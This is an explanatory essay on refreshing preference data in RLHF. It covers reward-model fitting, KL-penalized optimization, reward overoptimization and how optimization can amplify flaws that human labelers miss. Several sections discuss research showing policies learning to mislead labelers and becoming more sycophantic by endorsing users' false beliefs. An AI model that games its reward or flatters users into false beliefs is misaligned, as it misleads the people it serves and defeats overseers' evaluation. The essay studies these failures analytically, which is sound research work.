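# On-policy preference data collection and the blind spots of human labelers

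## How preference data are refreshed during training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Training changes what the language model writes, so developers often sample responses from the newest version, have people compare those, and fit the reward model again.

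Researchers disagree about what fresh comparisons accomplish. One argument is that they are the only way to find out what the reward model gets wrong. The opposing argument is that a heavily trained language model tends to write responses that people misjudge, so new comparisons confirm the old mistake. Both arguments depend on how the procedure works.

The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *labelers* are the people who compare responses.

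### From comparisons to scores

A labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. A single choice is weak evidence of which response is better, because labelers often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

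Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score r and lets the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead means 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

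The reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer returns a single number instead of the next word. Developers adjust it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons, where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. Since only differences between scores enter the formula, their absolute level is arbitrary.

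The formula allows for labeler error. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, reasoning that people keep making errors even when one option is plainly better. Under that assumption, the predicted probability becomes 0.9 × σ(difference) + 0.05. This correction moves every prediction toward one half but never past it.

More comparisons of the same kind do not correct a mistake that labelers share. Suppose labelers choose the worse of two responses 70% of the time because it sounds more confident. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the worse response ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than the better one. Ten times as many comparisons would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. A *blind spot* is a flaw that labelers systematically fail to penalize, as in this example.

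### From scores to a policy

Next, developers train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and they charge it for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the quantity to be maximized as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to y, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward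 model was trained.

For this objective the best possible policy has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective's average value for any policy π equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

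Because of the exponential, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in how often the ideal policy writes each response. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often and the reward model scores one of them half a point higher, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 0.5, and 148 times as often when β is 0.1.

Developers choose even smaller values of β. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open chat models, gives a β of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, applied to standardized scores. At 0.01, a lead of a tenth of a point would multiply a response's relative frequency by about 22,000. No training run of ordinary length gets that far, and Meta stopped after 200 to 400 iterations, using held-out prompts to decide when. The formula is best read as the direction in which training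 pushes the policy. How far the policy moves depends as much on when developers stop training as on the formula.

Some developers use rejection sampling instead of the gradient method. They draw several responses to a prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the policy on it. Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat. Like the gradient method, rejection sampling pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

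### A refresh round

The reward model learned from responses that an earlier policy wrote, but the newly trained policy writes different ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that after optimization the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, which they attributed to a lack of data in that range. Theorists call this problem poor *coverage*, meaning that the labeled responses do not represent those the policy may produce.

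A refresh round is the usual remedy. In outline, following the definition in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025):

1. Developers draw prompts and sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Labelers choose the better response in each pair.
3. Developers add the new comparisons to the old ones and train the reward model on the whole set.
4. They optimize the policy against the new reward model, and the next round begins.

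Preference data are *on-policy* if the responses being compared come from the current policy, and *off-policy* if they come from anywhere else, such as an earlier policy or a public dataset. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners often use "on-policy" more loosely, for preference data sampled from any model in the current family.

In practice, rounds depart from this outline. Bai and colleagues worried that optimization narrows the range of a policy's responses and would make the new data monotonous, so they gave labelers several snapshots from different stages of training at once. Meta sampled the two responses in a pair from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. It also kept its off-policy data, about 1.5 million public comparisons according to *Iterative Preference Learning from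 Human Feedback* (2023), in the training mix throughout. In step 3, developers can pool the data from every round, draw a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or keep only the latest round's data.

The best public figures on how quickly a reward model becomes outdated come from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which followed Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Between September and December 2024, the developers trained four successive reward models, each on all the comparisons collected so far, and checked how often each one predicted the labelers' choices. On the next batch, which it had not seen, a reward model was right 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After retraining with that batch included, accuracy on it rose to between 72% and 74%. For comparisons that labelers made while chatting live with the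 chatbot, accuracy on unseen batches was lower, at 50% to 55%.

These figures overstate the effect of the policy change alone, because the prompts also changed from batch to batch and the alternative responses came from a pool of policies or from rewriting prompts that experts had designed. Still, they show that a reward model only weeks old can be nearly useless on the comparisons its developers now care about.

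The same project provides an example of *overoptimization*, which is training past the point where raising the reward-model score improves responses. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons scored by the reward model trained on user traffic, while successful versions typically won 50% to 65%. With real users, a measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and the number who engaged hardly changed. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

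Bai and colleagues tested directly whether refreshing preference data improves the policy. They trained one policy from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models, and another from a set of the same size in which a third of the comparisons came from refreshed policies and another third from rejection sampling. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because the two sets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain this preference. But crowdworkers had also supplied the training labels, so the result shows that refreshing produces responses labelers like more. It doesn't show whether those responses are better in ways labelers cannot see.

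### How the practice spread

Researchers have refreshed preference data during training since the start of modern RLHF. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, running labeling, reward fitting and policy training at the same time. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long. They reported that collecting feedback during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

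*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) required fast turnaround from labelers, even for experiments that did not need it, in the initial belief that online data collection "would be crucial." A year later, Stiennon and colleagues gave up continuous collection and instead sent labelers large batches of comparisons, retraining on the accumulated data between batches. Batches became the norm, with Anthropic refreshing its models roughly once a week in 2022 and Meta gathering labels weekly for Llama 2. Meta warned that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without samples from the latest model version.

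Public sources for 2025 and 2026 describe the practice of refreshing preference data, but they don't count how many developers do it or how often. Wolf and colleagues call it widespread in industry. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that in production the pipeline is "rarely a single pass" and that preference data and reward models change from one iteration to the next. According to Lambert, vendors deliver human comparisons in weekly batches, and a six-week contract for around $500,000 counts as small. He also says that the need for on-policy data is an assumption that is "not well documented". Large developers probably refresh their preference data routinely, but Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows how labeling for the latest models is divided between people and other AI systems.

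### What is wanted, what labelers approve, what the reward model predicts

So far "better" has meant whatever labelers choose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, pull three rewards apart:

- R* is what developers really want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it may take several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for routine training.
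- R^human is what labelers approve, usually one person working against the clock.
- R^train is what the reward model predicts, and it is the only one of the three that the policy is trained to raise.

One of the two kinds of flaw that can go uncaught is a *visible flaw*, which the reward model overrates but labelers mark down when they see it. For example, the reward model for Meta's chatbots favored English responses to Hindi prompts. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct the bias and fine-tuned the policy on selected examples, and the failure rate on language matching dropped from 75% to 1.5%. Because Meta did both at once, the drop cannot be attributed to the comparisons alone.

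A *hidden flaw* is one that both the reward model and the labelers rate too highly. The 2019 work on language models had a similar problem. Its summarizing policy copied sentences from the source text, and Stiennon and colleagues report that its labelers preferred copied summaries and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. The copying persisted even though the project collected comparisons during training from the current version of the policy.

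Whether a flaw is visible to labelers depends on who they are and the conditions they work under. A hurried contractor may miss a flaw that someone with better instructions or an extra hour would notice. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. As a result, the labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

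With the three rewards on a common scale, the reward model's score splits into parts:

R^train = R* + (R^human − R*) + (R^train − R^human)

The first bracket is the labelers' error, and the second is the reward model's error in predicting the labelers. Substituting this sum into the formula for the ideal policy gives each part its own exponential factor. Being overrated by a given number of points therefore raises a response's probability exactly as much as being better by that number of points. In this effect, called *adversarial selection*, optimization favors the responses that its judge overrates, as an opponent who knew the judge's weaknesses would.

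A policy can learn to mislead labelers without modeling them or aiming to fool them, just as bacteria can become resistant to a drug without planning to. Developers don't have to intend it either. Wen and colleagues study cases where nobody designed the reward, the data or the prompts to produce misleading answers.

Fresh labels measure R^human. When the reward model overrates a response with a flaw that labelers can see, the new labels contradict its score, and retraining can lower it. If labelers miss the flaw, their labels agree with the reward model and don't correct the score. The effect of a refresh round therefore depends on whether the reward model's errors or the labelers' errors dominate among the responses the optimized policy now writes.

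## The case that sampling from an optimized policy selects for labeler errors

Optimization determines which responses labelers see. The argument against sampling from an optimized policy is that labelers' errors come to dominate the new data, and each refresh round trains the reward model on those errors again.

The argument has five steps:

1. Optimization raises the share of responses that the reward model overrates.
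2. Comparisons sampled from the optimized policy contain overrated responses in the same raised share.
3. Labelers mark down the visible flaws in these responses and approve the hidden ones.
4. A reward model retrained on their labels loses its bonus for visible flaws and keeps its bonus for hidden ones.
5. The next policy, trained against this reward model, produces hidden flaws more often.

Different papers support different parts of this case. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimization moves a policy toward responses that its reward model overrates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* relied on fresh samples from the current policy, so it retrained the reward model 19 times in a run. Wen and colleagues argue that a reward model inherits the weaknesses of the people who labeled its training data, so a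 policy that exploits the model may also mislead those people. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that a reward model fitted to biased comparisons reproduces the bias and worked out when optimization amplifies it. Neither Wen's group nor Shapira's studied a refresh round.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) comes closest to describing the whole loop, in which a policy exploits a reward model's blind spots and so generates data that reinforce them. But these blind spots are the reward model's, and the labels come from a source that is correct by definition. Claiming that labelers keep the loop going requires combining this loop with the biased labelers of the other two papers, and none of the three papers does this.

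### Why selection favors errors

Choosing the highest score favors errors even when the scores are right on average. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and described it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate is too high. Picking the highest estimate favors both, so on average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate.

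The effect grows with the number of responses. Suppose several responses are equally good and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one point. On average, the model overrates the top-scoring response out of four by 1.03 points and the top-scoring response out of sixteen by 1.77.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the same effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Hu and Tang regard reward model overoptimization as the counterpart of this effect in RLHF.

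Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. If a score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, then

average quality at a given score = average quality overall + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V stands for variance. If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is real.

The optimizer's curse alone is a reason to refresh the data, because a second measurement with independent errors exposes the overrating. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh labels likewise expose the reward model's errors in predicting labelers, but not the labelers' own errors.

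The formula can also separate the labelers' error from the reward model's. Suppose quality has a variance of 2, the labelers' shared error has a variance of 1, and the reward model's error in predicting labelers also has a variance of 1, all independent. Then a response that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better than average, with labeler error and reward model error each adding 1 point to its score. As developers collect more comparisons and the reward model's error shrinks, labeler error accounts for a growing share of the remaining overrating. This is the best general reason to expect blind spots to matter more in later rounds.

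But random error cannot explain everything Gao and colleagues observed. Under Gao's formula, true quality always rises with the score. In their experiments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Policies trained against the smaller models first improved according to the large one, then got worse. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must break the formula's assumptions or that some other process was at work.

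Errors concentrated where the data are thin would produce such a decline. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a straight-line model predicts past outcomes almost perfectly but recommends the option at the very end of the range, which yields nothing. High accuracy on earlier comparisons therefore gives little assurance about the responses that optimization will pick. But this flaw is visible in the sense used here, because anyone who tried the option would see it fail. The case against fresh sampling requires flaws that labelers miss even when they examine the response.

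### An example with three kinds of response

In one hypothetical case, 90% of a reference policy's responses are sound, 5% have a visible flaw and 5% have a hidden flaw. The first reward model scores a response with either flaw 0.847 points higher than a sound one. For the hidden flaw, this bonus matches the labelers' choices, because they prefer the flawed response to a sound one 70% of the time, as with the confident-sounding response described earlier. For the visible flaw, the bonus is the reward model's own error.

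With a penalty β of 0.282, the ideal policy multiplies the relative weight of each flaw by exp(0.847/0.282), or about 20. The weight of sound responses stays at 90, while the weight of each of the two flaws rises from 5 to 100. Dividing by the total of 290 gives 31% sound responses and 34.5% with each flaw.

This can happen with modest optimization. If developers drew 11 responses from the reference policy and kept the highest-scoring one, it would be sound about 31% of the time, because each draw has a 90% chance of being sound and all 11 would have to be sound (0.9 to the 11th power).

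Developers now sample from the optimized policy. Labelers prefer a response with the visible flaw to a sound response only 30% of the time, so the retrained reward model scores it 0.847 points below a sound response. The bonus for the hidden flaw is unchanged. If developers optimize again from the original reference policy with the same β, the weights become 90 for sound responses, 0.25 for responses with the visible flaw and 100 for responses with the hidden flaw.

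| Policy | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After the first optimization | 31% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| After refreshing and optimizing again | 47% | 0.1% | 53% |

The refresh round raised the share of sound responses from 31% to 47% and nearly eliminated the visible flaw. But more than half of the responses now have a flaw that labelers tend to prefer, and the policy looks better to them than it ever has.

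The second optimization left the ratio of responses with the hidden flaw to sound responses unchanged at ten to nine. The hidden flaw's share of all responses rose only because the visible flaw's share fell. A third round under the same conditions would change nothing, so the hidden flaw can keep spreading only if those conditions change.

One such change is to the reference policy. Gauthier and colleagues note that practical algorithms can apply the KL penalty against the policy from the previous round instead of a fixed original. In the example, the second optimization would then start from 31%, 34.5% and 34.5%, and the hidden flaw would reach about 95%. With a fixed reference, the same labels and β lead to a stable mixture.

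The next table counts the comparisons that developers would get from 1,000 pairs, drawing both responses independently from the same policy.

| Comparison | Reference policy | First optimized policy | Second optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound responses | 810 | 96 | 224 |
| Hidden flaw against sound | 90 | 214 | 497 |
| Visible flaw against sound | 90 | 214 | 1 |
| Two flawed responses | 10 | 476 | 278 |

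When labelers compare a response that has a hidden flaw with a sound one, they prefer the flawed response 70% of the time. This produces about 63 wrong labels per 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, 150 from the first optimized policy and 348 from the second. The first optimized policy also yields 150 correct labels against the visible flaw, up from 63 with the reference policy, so the same batch of data discourages the visible flaw while reinforcing the hidden one.

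Labelers mislabel 70% of these comparisons throughout, so sampling from the optimized policy adds wrong labels by producing more such comparisons. Whether the additional wrong labels change the retrained scores depends on how the reward model fits them.

Agreement between labelers would not reveal the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports sending 5% of queries to five labelers each to measure agreement. In the example, two labelers who judge independently agree on 58% of comparisons between a response with a hidden flaw and a sound one (0.7² + 0.3²). They agree just as often when the flaw is visible and the majority is right.

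### When optimization makes a flaw more common

Shapira and colleagues replace the three types with a general condition. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but most of their mathematics applies to any flaw that a response either has or lacks.

Let g be 1 for a flawed response and 0 for any other. The ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so the flaw's new share is the reference policy's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share leaves

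change in the flaw's share = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over responses from the reference policy. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty's strength. The formula above keeps β for the strength itself.) The flaw becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that flawed responses carry more exponential weight than the others.

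For a flaw with reference share p, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among flawed responses and m₀ the average among all others. In the example, the hidden flaw has p = 0.05 and m₁ = 20. The other responses include those with the visible flaw, which brings m₀ to 2, and Z is 2.9. The change is 0.05 × 0.95 × 18 / 2.9, or 29.5 percentage points, which takes the share from 5% to 34.5%.

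The factor p(1 − p) limits the effect at the start. If the reference policy almost never produces a flaw, modest optimization can't raise its frequency by much, however highly the reward model scores it.

When optimization is weak, comparing the average scores of flawed and other responses is enough. Labelers affect that comparison only through mixed pairs, in which exactly one response has the flaw. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that labelers choose the flawed response in each mixed pair, then average them. If the reward model can match the labelers' preferences exactly, this average equals the gap between the two groups' mean scores. A positive average means that labelers have, in effect, taught the reward model to favor the flaw.

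Strong optimization can make a flaw more common even when flawed responses score lower on average than sound ones. Suppose labelers prefer a flawed response to a sound one 70% of the time in nine out of ten cases, but in the tenth the flaw is so blatant that they choose it once in 10,000 comparisons. Flawed responses then win 63% of mixed pairs, but the blatant cases pull their average score 0.16 points below that of sound responses. Weak optimization therefore makes the flaw rarer. At β = 1, though, the flaw becomes more common, because the policy drops the blatant cases and keeps the persuasive ones.

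Harder optimization can also make a flaw rarer, even one that labelers like on average, if the reward model scores outstanding sound responses highly enough. Suppose every flawed response scores 1 point, nine in ten sound responses score 0, and the tenth scores 5. Flawed responses have the higher average, 1 point against 0.5, and they become more common at β = 5. At β = 2, where optimization is harder, they become rarer because the weighting favors the few excellent sound responses. Shapira and colleagues give a general construction of this kind.

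Most of this theory assumes that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and that the policy reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues relax a third assumption, that the reward model can match labelers exactly, by requiring the labelers' bias to exceed a bound on the misfit. For instance, if all the preference probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by 5 percentage points on average, then an average log-odds above 0.56 in favor of the flaw (labelers preferring it about 64% of the time) guarantees that the flaw gets the higher mean score. Below the bound, the flaw can get the lower mean score even though labelers favor it, as the paper shows with a four-response example.

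Shapira and colleagues tested the theory by adding a user's doubt or mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from a model instructed to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and correction did on the rest.

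They then drew several responses from a separate policy and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports the covariance condition, although we would expect selection by a reward model to follow that model's preferences. A policy trained with PPO, a common gradient method, was also more sycophantic than the policy it started from.

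The tests measure how reward models score agreement, but they don't trace those scores back to particular choices by labelers. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the instructions used to produce the two sets of responses may have changed the responses' style as well as their accuracy. If so, a reward model that scores an encouraging tone highly would appear to reward sycophancy.

To correct the amplification, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty of β × ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every flawed response whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. In the first round of the example, the penalty for the hidden flaw would be 0.282 × ln(10), or about 0.65 points, and the flaw's share would stay at 5%. Among policies that don't increase the flaw, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. But the correction needs a detector that identifies flawed responses during training.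 Imperfect detectors exist for agreement with a false belief, but developers can't build one for a flaw that no one has noticed.

### What flawed samples cost in labels

Even if the surplus of flawed responses didn't harm the reward model, it would use up part of the budget. Lambert lists the cost of collection and the need to collect data on the current model's own responses as the two main challenges with preference data, and describes them as intertwined.

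In the example, 810 of every 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy are between two sound responses, but only 96 of every 1,000 from the first optimized policy are. The reward model learns from comparisons between sound responses what makes one better than another, such as a clearer explanation or a more useful level of detail. Of the 1,000 comparisons from the optimized policy, 476 are between two flawed responses. On a $500,000 contract, the amount Lambert gives for a small one, those 476 would cost about $238,000.

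Part of that money still buys useful data. Some of these pairs compare a response that has a hidden flaw with one that has a visible flaw, and others train the reward model on differences unrelated to the flaws. But a comparison between two responses with the same hidden flaw can't train the reward model to penalize that flaw, however careful the labeler is.

This limitation becomes severe when most responses contain the hidden flaw. In the version of the example with a moving reference policy, where the flaw reaches about 95%, some 911 of every 1,000 pairs contain it in both responses and only 82 pair a flawed response with a sound one. Developers who then hired better labelers would pay for 1,000 comparisons and get 82 chances to correct the error, because exposing the flaw requires a sound response to compare it with.

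Having fewer comparisons may, in itself, do less harm than these counts suggest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable improvement grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow between the trained and reference policies. They tested the relation with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a large reward model. If this relation holds exactly and K exceeds log M, losing half of 300,000 comparisons would reduce the attainable improvement by about 3%, and losing 90% would reduce it by about 10%.

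Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance. The square-root relation also assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about their quality and that the labels carry no shared bias. A refresh round violates the first assumption because an optimized policy produces responses selected for their scores, and labelers' shared blind spots violate the second. The relation can therefore help estimate the harm from having fewer labels, but it is a poor guide to the harm from comparisons that never include a sound alternative.

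The effect also depends on when labels are collected. The 2019 language model project requested labels faster early in a run than late, with three quarters of the labels remaining after the initial batch scheduled for the first half. Such a schedule collects most labels from lightly optimized policies, which have had less opportunity to accumulate overrated responses.

### The premises that need evidence

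The best-supported step in the argument is that optimization favors overrated responses. This follows from the exponential weighting whenever overrated responses carry more weight than the rest, and Gao and colleagues observed the resulting decline in quality. When both responses in a pair come from the current policy, fresh samples contain these overrated responses almost by definition. This holds less strictly when developers mix in samples from earlier snapshots, as Anthropic did in 2022.

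The claim that labelers approve what optimization produces needs direct evidence. Wen and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. The policy trains only on the reward model's scores, so it can mislead labelers only through flaws that raise those scores and also appeal to people, which they consider harder than exploiting the reward model alone. Labelers may therefore notice many of the flaws. But in the same study's timed evaluations, people accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF, which suggests that they miss some.

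The answer probably depends on who does the labeling. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers might reward agreement with a false belief because a supportive answer feels better or because they hold the same belief. If the second reason matters much, people who judge responses to their own prompts should be more biased than people who judge responses to someone else's. This is a conjecture, and the researchers do not test it.

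Retraining preserves the bonus for hidden flaws in the idealized case where the reward model reproduces the labelers' preferences exactly, because the number of flawed responses in the sample then doesn't affect the scores. A real reward model has limited capacity and data, so a surplus of flawed responses could push its errors in either direction.

The claim that each new policy contains more hidden flaws than the last is the least certain. In the worked example, it held for only one refresh round unless the reference policy moved. Gauthier and colleagues did find a self-reinforcing loop in simulation, most readily when the reward model was too small to represent what the simulated users wanted. That points to a weakness in the reward model rather than poor labeling, so better labelers would not fix it.

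## The case for labeling what the current policy produces

Both sides of the debate accept that an optimized policy writes the responses its reward model overrates. Supporters of fresh sampling see this as an advantage because, if optimization concentrates the reward model's errors in the policy's responses, sampling from that policy is the most efficient way to find them. Old comparisons can't show how labelers would judge a kind of response missing from the data. Giving more weight to the old comparisons that most resemble the new responses helps only if such comparisons exist.

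### How a fresh label corrects a score

How quickly new labels correct an error depends on how wrong the score is and how often labelers see the response. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this relation for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. DPO treats

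β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

as the score of response y and adjusts the policy so that chosen responses tend to outscore rejected ones. In one small training step, a response's score changes in proportion to

(win rate with labelers − win rate predicted by the current scores) × share of the data

with a further factor for how strongly the model's parameters affect that response. A reward model follows the same rule, because it minimizes the same loss with its own output as the score.

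In the worked example, the first reward model predicts that a response with the visible flaw will beat a sound one 70% of the time, but labelers choose it only 30% of the time. This gap of 40 percentage points is the same whichever policy supplied the response. However, the flaw appears in 5% of the reference policy's responses and 34.5% of the first optimized policy's, so a batch from the optimized policy lowers the flaw's score about seven times as fast. For the hidden flaw, labelers choose the flawed response 70% of the time, as the reward model predicts, so sampling the flaw seven times as often does not change its score.

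A response that never appears in the data gets no correction. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO has no signal to make an excellent response more likely if the comparisons leave it out. Both proofs treat responses as separate items, but in a real language model, similar texts share parameters. Kim, Bai and colleagues observed that training on one pair also raised the probability of a response that resembled the chosen one. Such spillover can help or hurt, and developers don't control its direction.

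### What coverage measures

The coverage coefficient expresses how poorly a dataset represents a policy. If μ(y|x) is the probability of response y in the labeled data, the coefficient for a policy π is

C = max π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

where the maximum runs over all prompts and responses. A coefficient of 1 means that the data and the policy have the same distribution. If the policy can write something that the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite.

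The coverage coefficient limits how much worse a reward model can perform on the policy's responses than on its training data. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one rare kind, which it overrates by 2 points. If those responses make up 0.1% of the labeled data, the average squared error there is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, and the reward model looks very accurate. If optimization then raises their share to 30%, the average squared error on the policy's responses is 0.3 × 2² = 1.2, which is 300 times as large. The coverage coefficient is also 300, because 30% is 300 times 0.1%.

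Now suppose there are 100 such kinds, each making up 0.1% of the reference policy's responses, and developers don't know which one the reward model overrates. To get 100 labeled examples of that kind, they would need to label about 100,000 responses from the reference policy. Even if they could list all 100 kinds in advance and produce each one on demand, they would need 10,000. If they optimize the policy first and then sample from it, about 330 responses are enough, because 30% of them are of the overrated kind. A fixed dataset has to be larger because it must cover every kind of response that optimization might favor, not only the kind that it did favor.

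The saving shrinks if each new round of optimization finds another overrated kind. Working through all 100 kinds would take about 33,000 responses, more than with the ideal list but a third as many as with the reference policy. Nobody has the ideal list, since it would have to name flaws that no one has noticed yet.

### Fresh responses without fresh labels

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved theorems that formalize this intuition. They compared DPO on a fixed dataset with ordinary RLHF, in which the policy keeps writing new responses during training and a reward model scores them. Both methods learn from the same old comparisons, so "online" in the theorems refers to fresh responses, not fresh labels, which they leave to future work.

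A case with three responses illustrates their first result, a failure of DPO. A reference policy writes A half the time and B half the time, and never writes C. Labelers like A and B equally. A policy that writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time fits these comparisons perfectly, because A and B still have equal scores and C never appears in the data. But since the reference policy never writes C, the KL divergence is infinite and the new policy's value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity. In ordinary RLHF, the policy would sample C during training and incur the KL penalty.

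The other two theorems bound the loss when coverage is good enough. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned scores on the reference policy's responses. The policy's shortfall from the best achievable value of the objective is then at most a constant times

C × √ε

for both methods, but C means something different for each. For DPO, C must cover every possible policy. For RLHF, it must cover only the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, that divergence is 2R′/β. The bound for RLHF is never worse than the bound for DPO and can be much better.

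With realistic settings, though, the KL limit still allows poor coverage. Raising a response's share from 0.1% to 30%, as in the example above, produces a KL divergence of only about 1.5. With scores between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the theorem allows a divergence of up to 20. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence, so they have to assume that the coefficient is reasonably small.

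The proposed remedy needs no new labels. It trains with DPO on the old comparisons while sampling from the current policy to measure and penalize its drift. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Some of the benefit of fresh samples therefore comes from measuring the policy's drift rather than from labeling the samples.

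### Fresh labels

Later theorems do include new labels. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyzed a simple procedure. At each step, a labeler compares one response from the current best policy with one from the reference policy. The developers then refit the preference model to all the data and compute the best policy under the new fit. Wu and colleagues proved that this procedure works without the bonus for uncertain responses that earlier theory usually added to make the policy explore.

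The measure is cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T steps. Regret grows as log T under the procedure, whereas the best earlier result for preferences of this general kind implied growth as √T. From 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons, √T grows about 32-fold while log T doubles.

The proof relies on the KL penalty. When true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can't make any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, so the reference policy gives some probability to every response the best policy can produce. The same factor appears in the regret bound. At a β of 1, the value in the paper's simulations, it is about 2.7. At 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at the 0.01 that Meta used for its smaller Llama 2 models (on a different reward scale) it would be so large that the guarantee would be useless in practice. The simulations had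 only six possible responses, so they don't show how the procedure performs on text.

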